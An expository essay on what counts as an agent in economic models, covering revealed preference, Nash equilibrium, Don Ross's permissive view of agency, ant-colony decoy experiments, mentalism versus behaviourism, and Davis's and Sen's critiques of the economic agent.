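# What counts as an agent in economic models, and how agents are inferred from stable outcomes

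## Preferences, equilibrium and the question of who is choosing

In economics, an agent is anything an economist models as having a preference ordering and a set of options to choose from. The textbook case is a shopper with a fixed budget, but economists apply the same mathematics to a household planning its savings, an airline setting its fares and a country negotiating a tariff. Because an agent need not be a human being, an economist has to decide which units to treat as agents before calculating anything. A unit is any candidate for the role, such as a person, a person during one period of life, a household or a firm.

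Treating a group as one agent or as several can change a model's prediction. An economist who models a married couple as one agent with a shared budget expects their spending to stay the same whichever spouse receives a state benefit, but has no general reason to expect this when modelling them as two agents.

### Preferences and utility

A preference ordering ranks options and must be complete and transitive. The notation x ≿ y means "x is at least as good as y, for this agent". Completeness requires that for any two options, x ≿ y or y ≿ x (or both, in which case the agent is indifferent). Someone who ranks tea against coffee but has no view on tea against cocoa, not even indifference, has incomplete preferences. Transitivity requires that if x ≿ y and y ≿ z, then x ≿ z, so someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa also prefers tea to cocoa.

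A utility function turns the ranking into numbers, with U(x) ≥ U(y) exactly when x ≿ y. Only the order of the numbers matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of an agent who ranks three bundles of goods in the order a, b, c. Their utilities can be 3, 2 and 1, or equally well 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000, so the first list does not mean that a gives three times the satisfaction of c. Every complete and transitive ordering of a finite list of options has such a function, but some orderings of infinitely many options do not. The standard example is a consumer who always wants more bread and looks at the amount of wine only to break ties. Economists usually rule such cases out by assuming that preferences vary continuously.

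Economists can't observe a preference ordering directly, so they infer it from choices, without asking about inner states. This method is called revealed preference. Its basic test is the weak axiom, which says that an agent that picks x when y is available never picks y when x is available. A diner violates the axiom by ordering soup one day and salad the next when both are on the menu both days. To rationalize a set of choices is to find preferences, for one agent or several, under which those choices are optimal.

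### Games and equilibrium

In a game, at least one agent can do its best only by anticipating how others will respond, whereas a shopper facing posted prices can ignore everyone else's plans. The agents in a game are called players. If a fugitive must cross one of three bridges while a pursuer with a gun waits at one of them, both are players. A strategy is a player's complete plan, with an action for every situation that could arise.

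A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma. The police hold two robbers and make each the same offer. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten years; if both confess, each serves five; if neither does, each serves two for a lesser crime. Confessing cuts a robber's sentence from ten years to five if the partner confesses, and from two years to none if the partner stays silent. So both confess, and neither can then gain by switching. Both would be better off if they stayed silent, but that is not an equilibrium, because either could then go free by confessing.

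Economists took the word equilibrium from physics, where it suggests a system at rest until something outside disturbs it. A stable state here means a pattern of behaviour that persists because choices, competition or selection return the system to it. A Nash equilibrium need not be stable in this sense. Like a pencil balanced on its point, a system can be at rest but not return to that state once disturbed.

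Economists treat whole economies the same way. Debreu (1974), in *Four Aspects of the Mathematical Theory of Economic Equilibrium*, begins from the idea that the observed state of an economy is an equilibrium among many agents whose interests partly conflict. The theory built on that idea derives the outcome from the agents, and inferring the agents from an observed outcome is a different and harder problem.

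### How the agent lost its human features

The agent in economic models was once a human being, or at least part of one, but before that it stood for a class. According to *The Strange History of the Economic Agent* (Foley, 2004), Adam Smith, David Ricardo and their contemporaries wrote about workers, capitalists and landowners, and treated a thrifty worker or a spendthrift capitalist as an aberration of no theoretical interest. John Stuart Mill put an individual at the centre in an 1836 essay. *The Birth of Homo Œconomicus* (Bee and Desmarais-Tremblay, 2022) traces economic man to that essay, in which political economy studies a being who wants wealth and can judge the means of getting it. Mill did not suppose that people were like this, and compared the definition to the geometer's line, which has length but no breadth.

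In 1862 William Stanley Jevons wrote that a true theory of economy had to go back to "the feelings of pleasure and pain", which made utility a quantity of sensation. One basket of goods might yield 20 units of it and another 25, in an example from Hands (2007), *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory*. Francis Edgeworth, writing in 1881, hoped for an instrument that would measure it. Jevons's consumer was plainly human, since the sensations took place inside a body, but was only part of a human being, because Jevons left conscience, compassion and religion to other sciences. In *The Economic Agent*, Don Ross (2012) describes the result as one aspect of a human animal, with one agent to each organism, an assumption so natural at the time that nobody needed to state it.

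By the early twentieth century, critics were attacking the psychology of pleasure and pain, and scientists had largely stopped accepting introspection as a kind of observation. In Bee and Desmarais-Tremblay's account, Vilfredo Pareto concluded that a scientific economics could keep its abstract subject only by giving up all reference to the motives of action. This left a disposition to choose, which economists draw as indifference curves, lines joining the bundles that a consumer ranks equally. Bruni and Sugden (2007), in *The road not taken*, treat this as the point at which psychology left the theory of choice. They argue that neoclassical economics had until then rested on theoretical and experimental psychology. John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen, who developed the approach in 1934, credited Pareto with replacing a quantity of utility with a scale of preferences.

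In 1938 Paul Samuelson complained that traces of the old utility concept remained in even the most modern work, and proposed to start from what consumers buy. *Rationality in Economics*, a survey of the field, describes the resulting theory, revealed preference, as a "much weaker concept of rationality". It requires only that a consumer's purchases fit some ordering, whereas classical utilitarians expected consumers to maximize one specific function.

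Scholars dispute how far Samuelson went. Ross reads *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947) as a theory with no agent in it. On this reading, Samuelson starts from total demand in a market, shows that demand with certain testable properties implies a set of preferences, and declines to ask whether anyone's psychology keeps those preferences steady. Hands describes Samuelson's 1938 programme more conventionally, as a behaviourist theory of what a consumer does. Ross's reading fits Samuelson's mathematics better than it fits his prose, which Ross admits is inconsistent on the point.

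If the agent did disappear, it soon returned for a technical reason. In 1954 Kenneth Arrow and Gerard Debreu proved that a competitive economy has an equilibrium under stated conditions, and such a proof must specify exactly who is choosing and from what. Debreu's Nobel lecture, *Economic Theory in the Mathematical Mode* (1983), lists them: "The agents are the consumers, the producers, and a fictitious price-setter." Each agent's action is a string of numbers, one for every commodity. A consumer who takes in two loaves and supplies eight hours of labour is (2, −8), and a firm's action has the same form with the signs reversed. In the simple case without firms, a consumer "is characterized by his demand function" and by the goods he owns at the start, and the model includes nothing else about him.

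The founding proof of modern equilibrium theory, by Arrow and Debreu, includes a price-setter whose job nobody does in a real market. They needed this agent because it turns the whole economy into something like a game, to which a theorem close to Nash's applies. The price-setter chooses prices to maximize the value of excess demand, the gap between what the other agents want and what is on offer. It therefore puts high prices on whatever is scarce, and it has nothing left to gain only when no good is in short supply.

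Debreu's *Theory of Value* (1959) simplified the proof and gave consumer theory the form textbooks still use. Its participants must be able to rank every possible state of the world and, Ross adds, must never change that ranking. Few people would recognise themselves in this description, but the formalism does not require its participants to resemble real people.

### A circular definition

Once economists had dropped pleasure and motive from the theory, they needed another way to define an agent, and their definition is circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for theorists who follow Samuelson, something counts as an economic agent if an observer can correctly describe its behaviour as maximizing some utility function, and a utility function is what an economic agent maximizes. The entry calls this a tautology but defends it as useful. The definition specifies what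 the theory is about and lets it cover a person, a bee, a firm or a country without any claim about what goes on inside them.

An agent's utility is by definition whatever its behaviour consistently tends to bring about, so no experiment can refute the general statement that agents maximize utility. For the same reason, saying that a bee visits clover because doing so maximizes its utility tells us nothing about bees. The explanation becomes informative when a modeller makes a specific claim that could be false, for example that this bee, over this afternoon, ranks flowers by nectar per minute.

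If a bee's foraging fits one utility function and the hive's foraging fits another, both the bee and the hive qualify as agents, and the circular definition doesn't help in deciding which to study. Some theorists want game theory to explain how players reason, so they would also require an agent to do some reasoning. Those who keep to the original definition require only consistent behavior, and accept that natural selection, culture or market competition may have produced it.

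### Apple, banana, cherry

A record of three choices shows how much the definition leaves open. Someone chose an apple over a banana, someone chose a banana over a cherry, and someone chose a cherry over an apple.

If each choice reflects a strict preference rather than indifference, no single utility function fits the pattern, because it would need U(apple) > U(banana) > U(cherry) > U(apple), which makes U(apple) greater than itself. The choices violate transitivity but satisfy the weak axiom, which forbids reversals between the same two options, because no pair comes up twice. A single chooser who decided between pairs this way would violate the weak axiom when choosing from all three fruits at once, because each fruit has already been rejected for one of the others.

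Perhaps a single, inconsistent agent chose apple over banana, then banana over cherry, then cherry over apple. An economist might then look for the agent's true ranking and treat one choice as a mistake. But three rankings fit equally well. Apple, banana, cherry makes the third choice the mistake, banana, cherry, apple makes it the first, and cherry, apple, banana makes it the second. On the strict definition, an agent must maximize something, and nothing here does, so there is no agent and no mistake.

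Or perhaps two flatmates share a fruit bowl and take turns. One ranks apple over banana over cherry and made the first two choices. The other likes cherries best and made the third. Both are consistent. The economist could just as well assign either of the first two choices to the second flatmate, because any two of the three choices fit a single ranking.

One person may also have made all three choices and come to prefer cherries after the second. This explanation uses the same two rankings as the one with flatmates, but assigns them to two periods instead of two people. Knowing the dates of the choices narrows it slightly, because if tastes changed only once, the odd choice has to be the first or the last.

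All three accounts fit the record, and the axioms give no reason to prefer one of them. Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that the data and stated assumptions do not single out one explanation. More data can help, but the conclusion still depends heavily on the assumptions. For example, photographs showing the same hand reaching for the fruit each time would suggest one person rather than two flatmates. They would rule out a second agent only on the assumption that one body houses one agent, which is part of what is in dispute.

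Economists tend to decide what counts as an agent by convenience. Foley observes that their agent is sometimes an individual, sometimes a household, a firm or a nation, and sometimes one part of a person in conflict with other parts, depending on the problem. Five views are more principled. The most permissive is that anything with consistent choices is an agent, whatever it is made of. The opposing view is that persons are the real agents, and that talk of other agents is an extension or a shorthand. A third view divides the person into several agents, such as time slices (the same person at different periods, treated as distinct agents) or competing parts of one mind. A fourth is that households, firms and groups can be agents in their own right, with preferences that need not match those of any member. The fifth is that stable arrangements, such as institutions and competitive markets,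 produce the consistency that makes something an agent, which reverses the usual order of explanation.

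## The view that anything with consistent choices is an agent

Don Ross, a philosopher and economist, has given the fullest defence of the most permissive of these views. In *The economic and evolutionary basis of selves*, Ross (2006) counts anything as an agent if a modeller can describe its behaviour well with a small set of consistency axioms. On this account, postwar economic theory has "no thesis at all about who or what agents are".

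The axioms also don't fix how long an agent lasts. In the model, an agent is just a preference ordering, so a new ordering means a new agent. A person who ranks beef above lentils until the age of thirty, and lentils above beef afterwards, counts as two successive agents. Ross takes this literally. Decades of experiments by behavioural economists, who study how people actually choose, have found that people's preferences shift and reverse, so he concludes that a human being acts as any particular economic agent only for limited periods, and in this respect is more like a country than an insect.

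This creates a problem for economists who advise governments, because they usually judge a policy by whether people get more of what they prefer. If a reform also changes what people prefer, the agents after it are different from the agents before it, and no single set of preferences can settle whether the reform was an improvement. Ross accepts this in the 2012 essay and falls back on a simpler standard, whether the policy makes human beings materially better off, so the purpose of economics is still to benefit people even though they are not the agents it describes.

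### Three readings of postwar theory

Ross offers three readings of the history of economics since Samuelson, as philosophical reconstructions rather than claims about what past economists had in mind. In the first, agents dropped out of the theory after the Second World War, and only the word came back. In the second, agents stayed but were no longer tied to individual people, whether or not economists noticed. In the third, Samuelson's agentless theory was a temporary departure, and the economic agent is still fundamentally the individual human being that Jevons had in mind. Ross attributes this last reading to behavioural economists who want to overhaul the discipline, and to followers of Amartya Sen, who attacked the standard economic agent as a "rational fool". Ross chooses to keep agents but separate them from people.

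Game theory is the main reason for keeping agents in economics. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave economists a way to model choosers with different aims whose results depend on one another. An economist who models an auction has to state what each bidder wants and which bids each can make, and a total demand curve does not contain that information. Ross argues that once economists talk about entities with different utility functions and strategies, it is obtuse to deny that they are talking about agents.

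Ross's other reason for keeping agents is welfare, which seems to favour treating people as the agents. Economists use general equilibrium theory, the theory of a whole economy that Arrow and Debreu completed, to determine when an outcome is efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. It is hard to see why efficiency should matter unless the preferences in the model at least resemble those of real people. Ross accepts that people's welfare is the right standard for judging an economy, but he argues that this doesn't make people the right units for explaining one.

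Ross argues that agents need not be people by pointing to what economists do. The agents in most applied models are firms or households, and in models of international trade they are often countries. Hardly any economist tries to establish a particular person's utility function in everyday work. Economists usually measure how total demand, production or saving responds to prices, interest rates and incomes.

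The best counterargument, in Ross's own view, is based on what economists do when such models fail. If a firm's choices are circular, they split the firm into a chief executive and shareholders with different aims. They split households into spouses, and a country's trade policy into a contest between industry lobbies and politicians. If the splitting always ends with people, people look like the real agents, and firms and countries look like stand-ins for them.

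Ross replies that this shows only that economists tend to split units whose choices are inconsistent. If economists treated people as fundamental, they would give a successful model of people more authority than an equally successful model of something else, and Ross does not find them doing this. The splitting doesn't always stop at people either, since some neuroscientists and economists now model groups of neurons as agents.

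Ross also cites a 1962 result by Gary Becker on the most basic regularity in consumer theory, that people buy less of a good when its price rises. Suppose shoppers have £12 each and choose at random among the combinations of apples and other goods that cost exactly £12. When apples cost £1, they can buy up to twelve and average about six. When apples cost £2, they can buy up to six and average about three. Demand falls even though nobody has maximized anything. This is good evidence that consumer theory does not depend on human psychology. But it equally supports the rival view that agents have disappeared, because random shoppers are not agents on Ross's definition either.

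### Microfoundations and the gravity model of trade

Since the 1970s economists have wanted models of whole economies to have microfoundations, which means deriving aggregate patterns from the optimizing choices of agents in equilibrium. Ross argues that "micro" here refers to the methods of microeconomics, which derive an outcome by finding an equilibrium among optimizers of any kind, and that philosophers have misread it as referring to small parts. On that reading, the requirement can look like a demand to explain economies by what individual people do.

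The gravity model of trade is Ross's main example. In a simplified notation, it is

M = α × Y₁ᵇ × Y₂ᶜ × N₁ᵈ × N₂ᵉ × Dᶠ × U

M is the value of a good flowing from country 1 to country 2. Y₁ and Y₂ are the two countries' incomes, N₁ and N₂ their populations, and D the distance between them. U is a random error, and economists estimate the constant α and the exponents from trade data. If b were 1 and f were −1, doubling the exporter's income would double the flow, and doubling the distance would halve it. The name comes from gravity, which also grows with size and weakens with distance.

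Jan Tinbergen introduced the model in 1962, and for years its only justification was that it fitted the data. According to Ross, economists did not accept it as a proper part of trade theory until they could derive it from the rational behaviour of countries seeking the best return on their labour, capital and other resources. James Anderson attempted this in 1979 by assuming that goods from different countries are imperfect substitutes, but critics called his derivation ad hoc. In 2001 Robert Feenstra and two colleagues published a derivation that many economists consider sufficient. It assumes that countries produce different varieties of goods and sell them cheaply in each other's markets, which trade economists call reciprocal dumping.

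Ross says the agents in this explanation are countries. Economists who accept the explanation do not also require a model of particular firms, let alone of managers and workers. They are satisfied that each country's trade uses its resources efficiently and that the resulting pattern is self-enforcing.

A critic could question whether countries are the agents here. Feenstra's derivation relies on monopolistic competition, which is ordinarily a theory of firms that each sell their own variety of a product, and dumping goods abroad is usually done by exporting companies. "Country" may therefore be shorthand for the firms inside it. The example is stronger evidence for the narrower claim that economists can be content with microfoundations in which no individual person appears.

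Some of the best-known models of business cycles, from the early 1980s, represent an entire economy as a single agent that lives forever. Ross explains that this makes sense if the choosers in a market differ only in whose profit each one pursues. The mathematics is then the same whether they are people, firms or something else.

Ross reads the dispute over "voluntary" unemployment the same way. When Robert Lucas and other new classical economists called all unemployment voluntary, commentators took this as a callous remark about the unemployed. Lucas was denying that a competitive market can settle into an equilibrium that wastes people's skills, and he protested that he was making no claim about any worker's state of mind.

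In a later paper, *Economics is converging with sociology but not with psychology*, Ross (2022) is less confident that economists themselves see it this way. Ross still holds that the official case for microfoundations was the practical one that a policy should not depend on people failing indefinitely to notice opportunities, but concedes that economists often talk as if economies break down into individuals, and that this intuition strengthens their attachment to microfoundations. Ross's interpretation therefore fits the models better than the beliefs of many people who build them.

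### Testing the claim about insects

If people are unsteady agents, economists need a steadier standard case. Ross suggested insects in 2006 because an insect does not seem to reverse its preferences over its life, and one utility function can therefore describe the whole animal fairly neatly. The insect is a simple case on which to settle the method before applying it to harder ones. Ross does not think that people or countries are assemblies of insect-like agents.

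Biologists have tested this claim about how insects behave by offering animals decoys, which are options worse than the others that can still change which of those the animals choose.

Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* reports that when honeybees and hummingbirds choose between two equally tempting sources of nectar, adding a third, inferior source can sway them towards one of the original two. An animal violates the weak axiom if it takes x when only x and y are on offer but takes y once a decoy is added, because x and y were both available each time.

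In 2009, Susan Edwards and Stephen Pratt looked for the same effect in whole colonies of *Temnothorax curvispinosus*, an acorn ant whose colonies of 50 to 200 can live inside one nutshell. When a nest is beyond repair, the colony moves together to a new one. Edwards and Pratt offered 26 colonies a choice of two artificial nests. Nest A had a dark interior, which suggests thick walls, but a large entrance that is hard to defend. Nest B had a small entrance but a bright interior.

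The colonies split about equally between the two. Edwards and Pratt then added decoys, such as a nest like B but even brighter, which might have made B look good by comparison. Scientific American reports that the decoys had no effect. But with only 26 colonies, the experiment could have detected only a fairly large effect. If the number choosing B had risen from 13 to 16, chance could easily have explained it.

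*Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals* (Sasaki and Pratt, 2011) strengthens the finding by comparing isolated *Temnothorax* ants with intact colonies on the same difficult choice between two nests. Isolated ants switched their preference depending on which unattractive decoy they had met, but colonies kept the same preference whether or not a decoy was present.

This is probably because most ants in a colony never compare nests. A scout inspects one site and, if it is good enough by that ant's own standard, goes back to fetch others. Once enough ants have gathered at a site, the colony starts carrying the rest of its members there. A poor third nest can't distort a scout's judgment if the scout has seen only one nest. An isolated ant has to visit the sites and compare them itself.

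Colonies did better than lone ants in other tests too. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018) describe them as less prone to choice overload, in which decisions get worse as the number of options grows. *Temnothorax* colonies also use their time more sensibly. When two nests are nearly equal, little is lost by picking the worse one, so a rational chooser should decide quickly. *Rational time investment during collective decision making in Temnothorax ants* found that lone ants make the human error of spending longer on such choices, but rock ant colonies do not.

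The colony is therefore a better agent than the ant by the consistency criterion, at least when choosing a nest. This supports Ross's general position, since the colony has steadier preferences than the individual organism. But it also counts against using insects as the standard case, because a single ant makes the inconsistent choices that insects were supposed not to make.

Neither solitary life nor a simple nervous system guarantees consistent choices, although a solitary insect might suit Ross better than social ones such as ants and honey bees. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports a complete preference cycle in a roundworm. At certain doses, the worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole.

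A population can produce such a cycle even if each member is consistent. For example, if three voters rank three candidates ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The researchers ruled out this explanation for their worms. But such cycles may be uncommon. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* notes that analyses of human and animal choices have found relatively few violations of transitivity.

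Colonies also aren't consistent in every situation. They recruit by positive feedback, since a site with more ants attracts more ants. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues, 2011) shows that the strength of feedback most likely to lead a group to its best option depends on the number of options. A group can therefore change its preference when an experimenter adds or removes an option, and Nicolis and colleagues argue that any group using positive feedback will look irrational under some conditions. A colony can therefore qualify as an agent when it chooses between two nests but not in some other task.

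### Whether any behaviour could fail the test

Ross can reconcile the single ant's behaviour with the criterion if a change of preference creates a new agent. An ant that switches nests after meeting a decoy is then one consistent agent followed by another. The objection is that this reasoning makes the criterion empty, because almost anything would satisfy it. A modeller can always write a utility function that gives 1 to whatever happened and 0 to everything else. Even a stone rolling downhill maximizes a function that ranks lower positions above higher ones.

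Ross argued in 2006 that economists should stop treating a system as an agent if contradictions run all through its behaviour, although they have good techniques for handling a few local ones. No evidence could show that a system was pursuing goals if the goals contradicted one another throughout. In Ross's view, people who resist this conclusion about human beings are assuming in advance that every organism is an agent.

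This does not rule out the stone, whose behaviour contains no contradictions. Ross stated a further condition in 2012, that treating something as an agent must yield "predictive leverage and explanation through integration with other established models". The stone fails this condition because attributing preferences to it adds nothing to what physics already predicts. The succession of ant agents also fails if the modeller has to see each choice before knowing which agent made it. A colony with a fixed ranking passes, because the ranking implies that a new decoy will not change the colony's choice, and an experiment could have shown that it does.

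Some critics doubt that economists ever reject a model on such grounds. Ross answers that the history of postwar economics is full of promising models that turned out to be false. The 2022 paper gives the recent example of cumulative prospect theory, a leading account of choice under risk. The theory includes a parameter for loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Glenn Harrison and Todd Swarthout found that it fitted laboratory data less well than some versions of a rival theory without that parameter. The result counted against a specific claim about what people maximize.

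Ross's condition therefore answers the charge of emptiness, but it also weakens the original view. Consistent choice is no longer enough, because the description must also add something useful to what other models offer, and whether it does can depend on the question. Treating an ant colony as the agent may be useful for predicting where the ants will live, while a biologist studying how a lone ant compares nests learns more from a model of the ant. The criterion therefore does not pick out one true agent in each situation. Ross accepts this, and says that economists may count as an agent whatever fills that role in a successful model.

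The condition is also harder to apply with few units to observe. Ross points out that the world has only about 200 sovereign states, and that attempts to explain economic outcomes by comparing countries have largely failed because there are too few independent cases. A model in which countries are the agents can be hard to reject for the same reason. This is less of a problem for the gravity model, since 200 countries form 19,900 pairs, although pairs that share a country are not independent.

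### Why Ross turned to sociology

By 2022 Ross was arguing that economics had more in common with sociology than with psychology. The paper describes agency in economics as nothing more than measurable effects on choices in equilibrium. It illustrates this with a man who feels shut out of powerful institutions and sings country songs about drinking on the job. A sociologist might want to know what his alienation is like and where it comes from, but an economist will be interested only if measuring such behaviour across a population helps explain what people choose.

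In Ross's deliberately simplified portrait, psychologists try to isolate what an individual mind contributes to behaviour, so they keep social influences out of the laboratory. Experimental economists increasingly introduce those influences, varying them between groups of subjects and measuring the effects. Many sociologists go further and treat people as temporary occupants of social roles that limit what they can do. This approach suits a theory whose agents need not be people. Ross, in his own work, treats persons as products of social coordination.

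As evidence of the shift, Ross cites Alexandre Truc's study of publications. Since the 1980s, behavioural economists have published in and cited psychology journals much less, while their links with other social sciences have grown from a low base. This is stronger evidence about which disciplines economists draw on than about what they take an agent to be, because an economist can borrow from sociology and still assume that every agent is a person.

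Defining agents by their preferences also creates a technical obstacle for the plan. Game theorists identify a player by its utility function and hold that function fixed until the game ends. A player can be an individual or a group that acts on a single utility function. A person whose preferences change when they take up a new role during the game does not fit this definition. Ross and two co-authors have tried to solve this by pairing two kinds of model. In one, social influence gradually changes people's preferences, and in the other, players with temporarily fixed preferences play an ordinary game. They demonstrated the link with simulations of games in which players decide how much to contribute to a common fund.

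## The view that persons are the real agents

People usually think that someone who takes on a new role halfway through a game is still the same player, even if they now want something different. Many economists and philosophers likewise regard persons as the real agents.

This view often comes with methodological individualism, the doctrine that a proper explanation of a social outcome traces it to what individual people want, believe and do. Economic practice seems to support the doctrine, because economists tend to split inconsistent households and firms into people but seldom repair a model of a person by merging that person into a household. Ross replies that economists divide whatever behaves inconsistently. This explains why they divide households and firms, but not why they so often stop at people.

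Gary Becker's model of the family let the husband's preferences stand for everybody's. Feminist critics objected that this leaves no way to distinguish a husband who gets his own way from a family whose members want the same things. Later economists gave husband and wife separate preferences and had them bargain. But the philosopher of economics John Davis (2001), in *Agent Identity in Economics*, argues that the bargaining models assume that the spouses are independent agents. An economist who starts with two bargainers can't tell whether two independent people negotiate and so create a household with shared aims, or whether the household was already an agent and gave each spouse the standing to negotiate.

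Methodological individualists can also argue that because households and firms consist of people, only people can make choices, unless there are mysterious group minds. Ross answers that scientists who study complex systems accept patterns that they cannot derive from the parts in isolation, without assuming anything supernatural. He also suspects that methodological individualism owed much of its postwar popularity to Cold War hostility to collectivism. He admits that he can't prove this, and a doctrine with political origins could still be true.

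The argument from composition also applies to people, because they consist of cells. Some neuroeconomists hope to replace talk of preferences with talk of brain processes. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, accept that everything is made of particles but call it a fallacy to conclude that the smaller parts must provide the better explanation. They are defending the study of minds against the study of brains, but the same reasoning would defend the study of firms against the study of people. Anyone who thinks the division should stop at persons needs a further reason, usually that persons have minds.

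### Preferences as states of mind

If preferences are states of mind, and only people and perhaps some animals have minds, then firms and countries are not really agents, even if we call them that. According to Thoma, in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, most philosophers of social science think that preferences are mental states that cannot be reduced to choices, while many economists still define preference by choice.

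Dietrich and List call these positions mentalism and behaviourism. Mentalists hold that preferences and beliefs are real even though, like electrons, they cannot be observed directly, while behaviourists treat them as a convenient way of redescribing what people do. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who argued for a "mindless economics" in 2008, hold that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory.

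The standard objection to behaviourism is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Guala (2019), in *Preferences*, illustrates it with two diners. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but thinks it is closed, so he goes to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent goes to Bella Napoli because he prefers it. They make the same choice despite having opposite preferences. An economist could tell the two cases apart by finding out what each man believes, but inferring beliefs from behaviour requires knowing the preferences first. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who has pressed this objection, instead defines a preference as a person's ranking of options in light of everything the person thinks relevant.

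Dietrich and List add an example from Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who would take the largest apple at home chooses a medium one when the host offers large, medium and small. When only the medium and small apples are offered, the guest takes the small one. The guest is only being polite, but choosing medium over small and then small over medium violates the weak axiom. The choices alone don't show whether the guest follows a norm, wants approval or has elaborate preferences about apples in company. These explanations can still predict different answers if the guest is asked, and different behavior in other situations.

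Their general argument starts from the fact that scientists ordinarily accept, provisionally, that whatever their best theories require is real. The best theories of economic decisions require something that functions as preferences and beliefs. If economics is a normal science, economists should accept that these are real. A behaviourist could reject the starting point, as some philosophers do even in physics, by refusing to infer that unobservable things exist. But that is a lot to give up just to keep minds out of economics.

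Defenders of revealed preference have found replies that concede less. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts only a "limited mentalism" about the options. In the pizzeria example, the modeller could describe Tony as choosing between a meal and a wasted walk, and Vincent as choosing between two meals. Choice can still define preference once the modeller has described the options as the chooser sees them. Even this small concession requires the modeller to know how the chooser sees the options, which is easier to make sense of for a diner than for a country.

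Another complaint is that a preference can't explain a choice if the preference is just a pattern of choice. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that a theory can explain by bringing many different facts under one pattern, without naming a cause for each. In *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences* (2023), Vredenburgh further argues that behavioural preferences can explain causally when different underlying mechanisms can produce the same preference. The dispute continues, and Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, finds it surprising that revealed preference theory has lasted so long after so much criticism.

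Even if the mentalists are right, it doesn't follow that persons are the agents. Dietrich and List identify mental states largely by their roles. Beliefs represent the world for an agent, and preferences move it to act. A firm's adopted strategy might play such a role as well as a person's desire does, and they explicitly allow that firms can be agents. To exclude firms, a mentalist needs a richer account of the mind, perhaps one that includes feelings, which economists have seldom used since Pareto. It is also unclear how much a mentalism based on roles adds to behaviourism. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* argues that claims about mental states defined this way reduce to claims about which inputs lead to which outputs.

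### Preferences as dispositions

Guala proposes a middle position, in which a preference is a disposition to choose in certain ways given certain beliefs. People knew that salt is disposed to dissolve in water long before chemists discovered why. Similarly, an economist can know that someone prefers one thing to another without knowing what produces the preference.

In Guala's view, different mechanisms can produce the same preference even in one person. Suppose Tony once got food poisoning from a pepperoni pizza. The next time someone offers him one, his stomach turns and he refuses. The time after that, he feels fine but remembers the illness and decides against it. Eventually he refuses out of habit.

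The causes may also lie outside psychology. A buyer might be comparing three cars, X, Y and Z. X is the most comfortable, followed by Y and then Z. The order is Z, X, Y on speed and Y, Z, X on price. Weighing all this is tiring, so the buyer compares two cars at a time and picks the one that is better on at least two of the three criteria. The buyer then chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. A hiring committee that votes on its candidates two at a time can produce the same kind of cycle, as the three voters with consistent rankings did.

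The buyer's cycle comes from a mental shortcut, so presenting the options more clearly might remove it. The committee's voting rules produce its cycle, which could occur even if every member reasoned flawlessly. Guala concludes that the buyer and the committee both have preferences in the economist's sense, but that psychology explains only the buyer's.

This is the most convincing treatment of the psychological argument, because it allows for what each side gets right. Choices don't define preferences, because they also depend on beliefs, and anyone who wants to know why people have the preferences they do should study human minds. But we can apply a theory of choice to a committee without claiming that the committee has a mind. On this view, persons are one important kind of agent among others.

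### What marks one agent off from another

Davis raises a different difficulty for theories that define agents by their preferences. He asks what distinguishes one agent from another, and what makes something the same agent after it has changed.

Suppose two sisters, Ann and Beth, rank every option alike. If a preference ordering is all there is to an agent, they would seem to be one agent, although they shop separately and have separate budgets. Davis argues that it is circular to distinguish them by saying that one set of preferences is Ann's and the other is Beth's, because an economist must already have picked out Ann to call the preferences hers. Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, made a similar objection to John Locke's theory that memory makes someone the same person over time. A memory has to be somebody's, so it presupposes the person.

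Preferences are no better for tracking an agent over time. In Becker's work on how people use their time, the skills people acquire make some of their preferences more important. Which skills they acquire depends partly on prices, and prices depend on what other people want. A man who learned the piano because lessons were cheap may care more about concerts ten years later. Other people's preferences have then helped form his, so his preferences are a poor way to track him as a distinct individual.

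Ross has an answer to both points. Since he counts a changed ordering as a new agent, he doesn't need preferences to track one agent through the change. He describes an agent as only a reference point for a utility function, an entry in an index that an economist draws up for a particular analysis. The economist can list Ann and Beth separately because their receipts arrive separately. This works in practice, but relying on it means conceding Davis's main point, because the economist uses the receipts to sort the choices before considering any preferences. In the record of the apple, the banana and the cherry, nobody had sorted the choices, and the axioms could not do it.

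Davis's argument does not establish that persons are the agents either. He defines agency as the power to initiate events and bring them about, and says economists should find out when individuals have this power instead of assuming they always do. He thinks theories built on groups are open to similar criticism. Davis (2012), in *The "Homo economicus" Conception of the Individual*, applies his identity criteria only to individuals but says they could extend to families, firms and governments. A person's body usually makes both criteria easy to apply, but a company with a registration number and continuous accounts is often easy to identify too.

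### Welfare and the rational fool

Economists normally judge a tax or a subsidy by its effect on people, which seems a good reason to include people in the theory. Sen's 1977 essay "Rational Fools" criticizes how economists have done this. They expect a single preference ordering to describe what a person chooses, what is good for that person and what the person thinks is right. Sen argues that these can differ, and that someone with only one ordering for every purpose would be a fool.

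Sen's main example of how people's choices can differ from what is good for them is the distinction between sympathy and commitment. You act from sympathy when the news that a stranger is being tortured makes you miserable, so that helping the stranger may also make you feel better. You act from commitment when you help because you think torture is wrong, although you expect to be worse off for it. An official who refuses a bribe out of commitment may end up poorer and no happier. An economist who treats the refusal as a preference, and the preference as a measure of welfare, will wrongly conclude that refusing was good for the official.

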